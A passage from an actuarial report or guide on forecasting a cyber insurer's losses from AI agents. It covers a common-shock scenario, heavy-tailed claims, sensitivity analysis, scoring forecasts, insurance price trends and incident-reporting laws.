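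In the central case, agents add 41 independent incidents a year. The shock causes 2,500 incidents once a century, which adds another 25 a year on average. These 66 added incidents cost an average of about $94,000 each, but almost no year would have 66. Agents also cause an unknown number of the 154 baseline claims, so the insurer can forecast the added incidents but not the total number that agents cause.

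### The largest claim, the largest event and the yearly total

The worst losses don't add up so simply. For independent claims that arrive at an average of λ a year, the probability that the largest one exceeds x is

P(max exceeds x) = 1 − exp(−λ × P(X exceeds x)).

Setting this to 1%, with 154 claims, means finding the loss that one claim in about 15,300 exceeds. With the earlier assumptions about the tail, the 1-in-100-year largest claim in the baseline stream is:

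- about $17 million if ξ is 0.5;
- about $132 million if ξ is 0.9;
- about $406 million if ξ is 1.1.

The assumed $250 million shock is about 15 times the first figure and about twice the second, but smaller than the third. Whether a common shock or a single disastrous claim is the greater danger therefore depends on ξ.

Policy limits protect an insurer well against one enormous claim but hardly at all against thousands of modest ones. If every policy has a $5 million limit, the insurer pays at most $5 million for even a $406 million loss. But it pays nearly the whole cost of the shock, because each of the 2,500 claims is far below the limit.

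The shock also shows why the insurer needs to separate incidents from events. The table gives 1-in-100-year losses for the central case, assuming no policy limits, a ξ of 0.5, and the same severity distribution for all 195 independent claims.

| 1-in-100-year loss | Without the shock | With the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Largest claim | $19 million | $19 million |
| Largest event | $19 million | $250 million |
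| Total for the year | about $40 million | about $260 million |

The first row doesn't change because no firm loses more than usual in the shock, so an insurer that tracked only its largest claims would miss it. The event curve counts all 2,500 claims as one loss, while the yearly-total curve also includes the year's other losses. When losses are heavy-tailed, a very bad year is usually a normal year plus one huge claim, so the total without the shock is roughly $21.6 million plus $19 million.

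Points on different loss curves can't be added together, because the worst years for each type of incident rarely coincide. Wilkins combined three commercial models in 2023 and reported catastrophe losses as a share of premium. For medium-sized firms' primary policies, the 1-in-200-year losses were 140% from failures of service providers, 97% from ransomware and 68% from data breaches. These sum to 305%, but the 1-in-200-year loss from all three together was 229%.

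The shock looks harsh compared with existing models. If the portfolio's premiums were 1.5 times its expected losses, or about $36 million, the shock would cost nearly seven times the yearly premium, and the worst malware scenario would cost about two and a half times. The models Wilkins combined put the 1-in-200-year loss at 83% of premium for small firms and 532% for large ones. Those models predate the wide use of agents, and Wilkins thought they might understate losses at small firms. Even so, an insurer should want more evidence before treating a shock this large as a 1-in-100-year event.

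### A cliff in the curve

The insurer would normally build the yearly curve by simulation. Wilkins describes a method that adds each simulated year's catastrophe losses to its ordinary losses. The basic version assumes the two are independent.

In the example, the insurer wants to know the 1-in-100-year total, which jumps when the shock's probability passes around 1%. The total is about $265 million if the probability is 1.1%, but only about $80 million if it is 0.9%. Nobody can estimate the probability of such an event that precisely. Even if it were known to be exactly 1%, a simulation of 10,000 years would usually contain between 80 and 120 shocks, so two runs of the same model could give very different totals.

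Averaging the losses in the worst 1% of years is more stable. When the shock's probability falls from 1% to 0.9%, that average drops only from about $270 million to about $260 million. It can't be used when the mean loss is infinite, but policy limits prevent that. The insurer should also print the whole curve so readers can see where it changes abruptly.

### Which inputs matter most

The insurer can rank the inputs by changing one at a time and leaving the others at their central values. The table assumes a $5 million limit on every policy, which lowers the central expected loss to $23.4 million. With that limit, the average loss in the worst 1% of years is about $271 million.

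| Input | Range tried | Expected yearly loss | Average of the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per firm in the shock | $20,000 to $300,000 | $21.4 million to $28.4 million | $71 million to $771 million |
| Firms reached by the shock | 500 to 5,000 | $21.4 million to $25.9 million | $71 million to $521 million |
| Yearly probability of the shock | 0.5% to 1.4% | $22.2 million to $24.4 million | $155 million to $273 million |
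| Attackers' use of agents | Low to high case | $22.4 million to $28.8 million | $270 million to $276 million |
| Incidents from firms' own agents | 5 to 60 | $21.7 million to $28.1 million | $269 million to $276 million |
| Tail parameter ξ | 0.5 to 1.1 | $23.4 million to $26.9 million | $271 million to $274 million |

The cost per firm in the shock affects the expected loss most, followed closely by attackers' agents and the firms' own agents. Only the three inputs that describe the shock have much effect on losses in the worst years. An insurer that wants to set a fair premium should therefore study how often everyday agent incidents occur. To judge whether it could go bankrupt, it should find out which providers its clients share and how quickly the clients could restore their data. The shock's probability may remain a guess for decades, but the insurer can learn a good deal about shared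 providers and recovery times from a questionnaire.

The ranking depends on who pays for the losses. Without policy limits, raising ξ from 0.5 to 0.9 would add about $23 million to the expected loss, more than any change in the table. The limits leave most of that cost with the firms.

Changing one input at a time also misses combinations. A shock that reaches 5,000 firms and costs each $300,000 would total $1.5 billion, twice the highest loss in the table. Wide reach and high losses per firm could well occur together, because a fault that takes longer to fix has more time to spread.

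### Reporting uncertainty and chance separately

Losses would vary from year to year even if the insurer knew every input exactly. The inputs are also uncertain, and better evidence could narrow that uncertainty but not the yearly variation. If a forecast blends the two into one range, the reader can't tell how much of that range more research could reduce.

Suppose one expert puts the shock's yearly probability at 0.2% and another at 1.8%. If the insurer trusts them equally, it should use the average of 1% to calculate next year's expected loss. The 1-in-100-year total is then about $260 million, but it would be about $42 million if the first expert were right and about $270 million if the second were. Reporting only the $260 million figure would hide this disagreement, which could change how much capital the insurer holds.

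A simulation with two loops can separate the effects of chance from uncertainty about the inputs. In the outer loop, the computer samples one complete set of inputs, such as a shock probability, a number of firms reached and a value of ξ. In the inner loop, it holds those inputs fixed, simulates many years and plots an exceedance curve. Repeating this 500 times gives 500 curves. The spread of losses along one curve comes from chance, and the distance between curves comes from uncertainty about the inputs. If inputs that are likely to rise together are sampled independently, the curves will look closer together than they should.

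Similarly, an insurer that combines several commercial models should show each model's loss curve beside the combined one. Wilkins blends three models by lining up their results by simulated year and choosing one of the three at random for each year. This produces an average curve, which doesn't show how much the models disagree. For example, two models might put the 1-in-200-year loss at $50 million while the third puts it at $400 million.

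For the portfolio, a short report could give the two kinds of variation on separate lines:

| What varies | Result |
|---|---|
| Chance, with the central inputs | The yearly total is roughly $14 million to $36 million in 19 years out of 20 |
| The inputs, from the low case to the high case | The expected yearly loss is $19.1 million to $42.2 million |
| The shock, if it happens | The loss is $50 million to $750 million, with $250 million as the central case |

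The range on the first line assumes that claims arrive independently, so it would be wider if it accounted for years in which attacks surge everywhere. The shock has its own line because it falls outside that range, and a reader who saw only the range might think $36 million in reserves was nearly always enough.

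## Testing the forecast and revising it

The central forecast is that the portfolio will lose an average of $24.1 million a year. A single year's losses cannot confirm or refute an average, so the insurer has to restate its forecast as predictions about things it can count.

### Writing predictions that can be scored

A testable prediction specifies a population, a period, a threshold for what counts, a counting source and a date for settling the result. For the portfolio's ordinary and agent-caused claims, leaving out the common shock, the insurer might write:

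"We give a 95% probability that our claims file on 31 December 2028 will list 110 to 300 incidents at the 10,000 firms we insure on 1 January 2027, counting only incidents that began in 2027 and cost at least $10,000."

The range comes from a negative binomial distribution with a mean of 195 and a k of 17, the value in the earlier example. The insurer waits a year before settling the prediction to allow for late reports and costs. It should also write separate predictions for ransomware, email compromise and clients' own agents, since the total can be correct only because two errors cancel out.

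Published predictions are usually vaguer. Experian, a credit-reporting company that also helps firms respond to breaches, lists AI overtaking human error as the top cause of breaches in its *2026 Data Breach Industry Forecast* (2025). In the detailed text, it says only that AI agents "may" do so, which no outcome could prove wrong. There is also no agreed measure of how many breaches human error causes. Experian puts the share at 68% to 95%, depending on the study.

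Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) classifies only 8% of breaches as "miscellaneous errors", down from 25% two years earlier. But people contributed to 62% of breaches in the same data, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). By IBM's count, attackers used AI in about a quarter of breaches, which is more than the narrow measure of human error and far less than the broad one. A deepfake call that fools a clerk would also count as both AI and human error. Experian's prediction therefore can't be resolved as written, and none of these figures shows that agents are the leading cause of breaches.

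The insurance broker Aon forecasts that nearly 20% of cyberattacks will involve generative AI by 2027, according to Carrier Management. The research firm Gartner (2024) had predicted 17% by the same year. The closest available test is IBM's annual study, which found that attackers used AI in 16% of breaches in its 2025 edition and in one in four in its 2026 edition, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). By that measure, both forecasts were too low, since AI use passed them before 2027.

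IBM counts breaches, while Aon's forecast covers attacks, most of which fail without anyone recording them. IBM also describes its figure in more than one way. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) gives it as the share of organisations that reported AI-generated attacks. Aon's forecast also doesn't define "involve", which could cover anything from a spell-checked phishing email to a break-in that an agent carried out alone. The forecast has probably come true if "involve" is read loosely, but that is little evidence about attacks by agents.

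Forrester's prediction is the easiest to check. The research company expected written cyber premiums to grow by 15% in 2026 because AI gives firms more to protect and criminals better tools, according to Insurance Journal's *Forrester* (2025). US insurance regulators publish premium totals through their association, the NAIC, so the US figure for 2026 should appear in 2027. Whoever checks the prediction has to choose beforehand which total to use, since NAIC's *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025) shows that premiums for 2024 fell by 7% across the whole US market but by only about 2% among US-based insurers.

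The evidence so far makes 15% growth in premiums look difficult but possible. Cyber insurance prices fell by 4% worldwide in the third quarter, according to data from the broker Marsh reported by Hemenway (2026) in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*. At those prices, the amount of cover sold would have to grow by about 20% (1.15 ÷ 0.96) for premiums to grow by 15%. Growth in volume can outweigh falling prices, as it did in the US in 2025, when premiums rose by 11% and the number of policies rose by 35%, according to Claims Journal's *AI Use in Cybersecurity Could Show Holes in Short Term, Says Fitch*. The average premium per policy therefore fell by about 18%, so even 15% growth wouldn't show that insurers thought the risk had increased.

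A newer prediction from Gartner (2026) is a better example because it specifies a population, a threshold, a date and a starting point. Gartner expects 25% of companies' generative AI applications to have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. A fair test would also need a definition of "minor" and a source that outsiders can check.

### Scoring counts and amounts

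The logarithmic score measures how well a forecast predicted a count. If n incidents happened, the score is

−ln P(N = n),

where P is the probability the forecaster gave to that number beforehand. Lower scores are better. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they really believe.

Suppose two analysts both expect 195 claims a year. One uses a Poisson distribution and the other a negative binomial with a k of 17. Their scores for two possible years are:

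| Actual claims | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 260 | 13.5 | 5.8 |
| Both years | 17.1 | 10.7 |

The Poisson forecast does better in the ordinary year because it concentrates its probability near 195 claims, but much worse in the year with 260 claims because it gives exactly that number a chance of about 1 in 700,000.

One year's total rarely shows whether the adjustments for agents improved the forecast. They raised it from 154 claims to 195, but even a total of exactly 195 would be only 1.6 times as likely under the adjusted forecast as under the original, using a k of 17 for both. A separate count of incidents caused by clients' own agents would be more informative, because the adjustments add 20 of these to the forecast.

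For amounts of money, forecasters often publish quantiles, the levels that losses will stay below with a stated probability. The pinball loss scores a quantile forecast. If q is the forecast for probability τ and y is the actual loss, the score is

- τ × (y − q) when y is above q;
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) when y is below q.

Suppose one analyst says that the yearly loss has a 90% chance of staying below $30 million, and another says $40 million. If the loss is $22 million, they score 0.8 and 1.8, counting in millions. If it is $45 million, they score 13.5 and 4.5. The higher forecast scores 1 point worse in an ordinary year and 9 points better in a bad one, so it does better overall only if bad years come more than once in ten, the rate at which losses should exceed a 90% quantile.

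### Why extremes resist testing

The same scoring rule, in which lower scores are better, can favour a dangerously low forecast of the 1-in-100-year loss for decades. The forecast is about $260 million if the model includes the common shock and $40 million if it doesn't. In a year with $22 million of losses, the two forecasts score 2.4 and 0.2, so after 30 such years the totals are about 71 and 5. An insurer that chose its model by past scores would have dropped the shock long before then. If the shock then happens and the year's loss is $272 million, the higher forecast's total rises by 12 and the lower one's by 230.

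Years without a catastrophe are generally weak evidence that catastrophes are rare. The probability of ten such years in a row is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 if a catastrophe is a 1-in-100-year event and 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 if it is a 1-in-10-year event. Ten years without one therefore favour the lower rate by only about 2.6 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would end up 72% confident in the lower one.

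It would take about 32 years without a catastrophe to favour an annual rate of 1 in 100 over 1 in 10 by odds of 20 to 1. Ten such years would hardly distinguish a rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 200, because the probability of seeing no catastrophe in that time is 0.90 under the first rate and 0.95 under the second. A single year with a catastrophe favours the 1-in-10 rate over the 1-in-100 rate by 10 to 1. These calculations assume that the risk stays constant, which is hard to believe of AI agents over ten years, let alone 32.

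### Near misses and pooled data

Near misses let the insurer test parts of a catastrophe forecast before a catastrophe happens. For example, the shock's 1% probability starts from a 20% yearly chance of a seriously faulty update, and such updates should be common enough to count. Suppose the insurer treats the 20% as equivalent to seeing one such update in five years, and then sees two more in the next two years, both harmless. The gamma-Poisson formula gives a new rate of (1 + 2) ÷ (5 + 2), or 0.43 a year, which raises the shock's probability to about 2.1%.

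That calculation assumes that each faulty update is as likely as before to end in disaster, which may be wrong. A scare could lead providers to release updates more gradually, making the next fault less dangerous. Counts of near misses also depend on how hard people look for them. Anthropic found its test accidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, so a sudden rise in the count may reflect better detection. People who have caught every problem in time may also start to assume they always will.

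Pooling claims with other insurers helps most with ordinary losses. Twenty insurers of this size would together collect 200,000 firm-years of data every year, enough to estimate frequencies and the tail of individual losses much sooner. But if their clients use the same few models, one faulty update would hit all 20 insurers in the same year, so ten years of pooled records would still contain only ten years of experience with common shocks. An analyst who treated them as 200 independent years would conclude that a record with no common shocks favoured the lower rate by about 190 million to 1, instead of 2.6 to 1.

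Some US law encourages companies to share information about threats, but it doesn't cover losses. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators want Congress to renew the main programme for ten years. Renewal could help insurers understand how attacks are changing, but they would still need to pool claims data to learn what the attacks cost.

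### What falling insurance prices show

Forecasters can check their forecasts against cyber insurance prices. In 2026, Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said that AI had increased cyber risk tenfold, according to The News International's *Jamie Dimon warns Anthropic Mythos sent AI cyber risk up ‘10-fold’* (2026). Yet global cyber insurance prices fell in the third quarter of that year for the 13th quarter in a row, according to Marsh, although US prices had stopped falling.

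Falling prices are good evidence against a tenfold rise in claims but poor evidence against a modest one. Suppose an insurer pays out 60 cents in claims for every dollar of premium. If claims rose tenfold, it would pay out $6 per dollar and soon fail, so insurers who expected that would not be cutting prices. A 20% rise would take payouts to only 72 cents, which an insurer might accept to keep its customers. Dimon may not have meant claims, since he spoke of AI creating vulnerabilities that people hadn't known about, and ten times as many known flaws wouldn't necessarily cause ten times the losses.

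Competition and excess capital probably explain much of the fall. Marsh reports that commercial insurance prices fell by 5% on average and property prices by 10%, so cyber prices fell slightly less than average. Marsh attributes the declines partly to a quiet US hurricane season, which left insurers with more money to put at risk. That may have helped lower cyber prices too. In Aon's *Cyber 2026* (2026), Brent Rieth, the broker's global cyber leader, says that losses are hurting insurers' profits but that new capital is offsetting the pressure to raise prices.

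Insurers may also be setting prices mainly from past claims, according to analysts cited in *AI威脅驟增十倍？* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. The report adds that Evan Greenberg, Chubb's chief executive, doubts whether current terms and prices adequately cover AI risk.

Exclusions are a weaker explanation so far. Carrier Management reports that insurers have mostly clarified how existing policies apply to AI instead of excluding it, and Marsh found that commercial buyers could generally get broader cover. However, Aon's *AI Risk 2026* (2026) warns that some apparent clarifications narrow what a policy covers.

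The evidence on actual claims is mixed. Coalition's overall claim frequency has been fairly stable, and Chubb's *Cyber Claims Report* credits AI with reducing the number of claims by improving detection. But Aon's data show a 74% increase in ransomware claims worldwide in 2025. *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) cites figures from the broker Lockton showing that average premiums fell by about 11% that year while incidents became more frequent and severe.

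Future data could separate these explanations:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Competition | Prices fall fastest for the kinds of client that new insurers are pursuing |
| Excess capital | Cyber prices rise after a costly hurricane, although cyber claims haven't changed |
| Reliance on past claims | Prices start to rise a year or two after claims do |
| Exclusions | Prices hold steady where policy wording is unchanged, and insurers reject more AI-related claims |
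| Few actual claims | Claims per policy stay flat or fall, for the same cover and kinds of client |

The loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, can rise because claims increase or because prices fall, so it can't separate the two by itself. Snape (2026) notes in *Cyber rates keep falling* that US loss ratios are rising, but an 11% price cut would raise a 60% loss ratio to 67% even if claims stayed the same.

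Prices also reflect only the losses that insurers cover. BIS, an organisation of central banks, cites an estimate that insurance covers about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. The insurer in the example can treat falling prices as mild evidence against the high case for ordinary claims, but not as a reason to lower its estimate of the common shock.

### What incident-reporting laws will add

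The US law CIRCIA will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. According to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026), the law applies to a broad range of operators in 16 sectors, but the details depend on a final rule. CISA sent that rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026), and the rule was still awaiting review on 10 November.

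Several other duties already apply:

| Law or rule | Status | What it can yield |
|---|---|---|
| SEC disclosure rule (US) | In force | Public filings by listed companies within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, often without a loss figure |
| CIRCIA (US) | Awaiting the final rule | Confidential reports to CISA, which must publish anonymised summaries |
| NIS2 (EU) | In force through national laws | A warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month, mostly unpublished |
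| DORA (EU) | In force since January 2025 | Reports to supervisors of major incidents at financial firms |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Set 11 September 2026 as the start of reporting | Reports by manufacturers of severe incidents and of flaws that attackers are exploiting |
| AI Act (EU) | In force for the most capable general-purpose models | Developers' reports of serious incidents to the EU's AI Office |

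None of these laws creates a public list of agent-caused incidents and their costs, but they could still help forecasters see which attack methods are becoming more common among reported incidents. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA's form now includes details from MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack methods that SaferAI's model also uses. Estimating success rates would also require data on failed attacks, which victims seldom report.

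Like earlier disclosure laws, a new duty to report incidents can raise the number of reports even if incidents don't increase, so the forecaster should start a new data series on the date the duty begins.

### A routine for revising the forecast

The insurer should decide in advance what evidence would change each input. Otherwise it may overreact to alarming news and ignore slow changes in its own claims. The following triggers suit the example portfolio:

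| Indicator | How often to check | What should prompt a change | Input to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware claims | Quarterly | 23 or more within a year | Uplift from attackers' agents |
| Incidents from clients' own agents | Quarterly | Any new data, using the gamma-Poisson formula | Incidents per deployment |
| Clients' AI providers and agents' permissions | Twice a year | A change of 250 firms in the largest shared group | Firms reached by the shock |
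| Clients' tests of restoring data | Yearly | A change of one day in typical recovery time | Loss per firm in the shock |
| Seriously faulty model updates | As they happen | Each update, or a full year without one | Probability of the shock |
| New AI models | At each major release | Criminals gain access to a more capable model | Share of attacks that use the best AI, and its uplift |
| Policy wording and reporting laws | When they change | Any change in which incidents the data include | Start of the data series |

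The ransomware trigger comes from comparing two forecasts. The central case is 15 claims a year, and the stress test, which assumes that all ransomware gangs use the best AI, is 33. Under a Poisson model, 20 claims would favour the central case by about 9 to 1, and 25 would favour the stress test by about 5 to 1. The lowest count that would favour the stress test is 23. Ransomware also surges for reasons unrelated to AI, so the insurer should at first move its forecast partway towards the stress test and check the claims for evidence of agents.

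Suppose the insurer initially estimates the incident rate for clients' own agents at 0.25% a year, weighted as if it had seen 4 incidents in 1,600 deployment-years. In the next six months it records 18 incidents in 4,000 deployment-years, when it expected 10. The new rate is (4 + 18) ÷ (1,600 + 4,000), or 0.39% a year, so the forecast for 8,000 deployments rises from 20 incidents a year to 31.

The insurer can measure the shock inputs directly, so they need no statistical test. Another 250 firms in the shared group would add $25 million to the shock's cost. Each extra day of recovery would add about $7,400 in lost profit per firm, or $18.5 million across 2,500 firms.

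The insurer should keep a dated copy of every forecast, with the reason for each change, and score the versions it used. It should also keep scoring a simple forecast with no adjustment for agents. If the adjusted forecast does worse than the simple one over several years, the separate scores for ransomware, email compromise and clients' own agents will help identify which adjustment to correct or drop.
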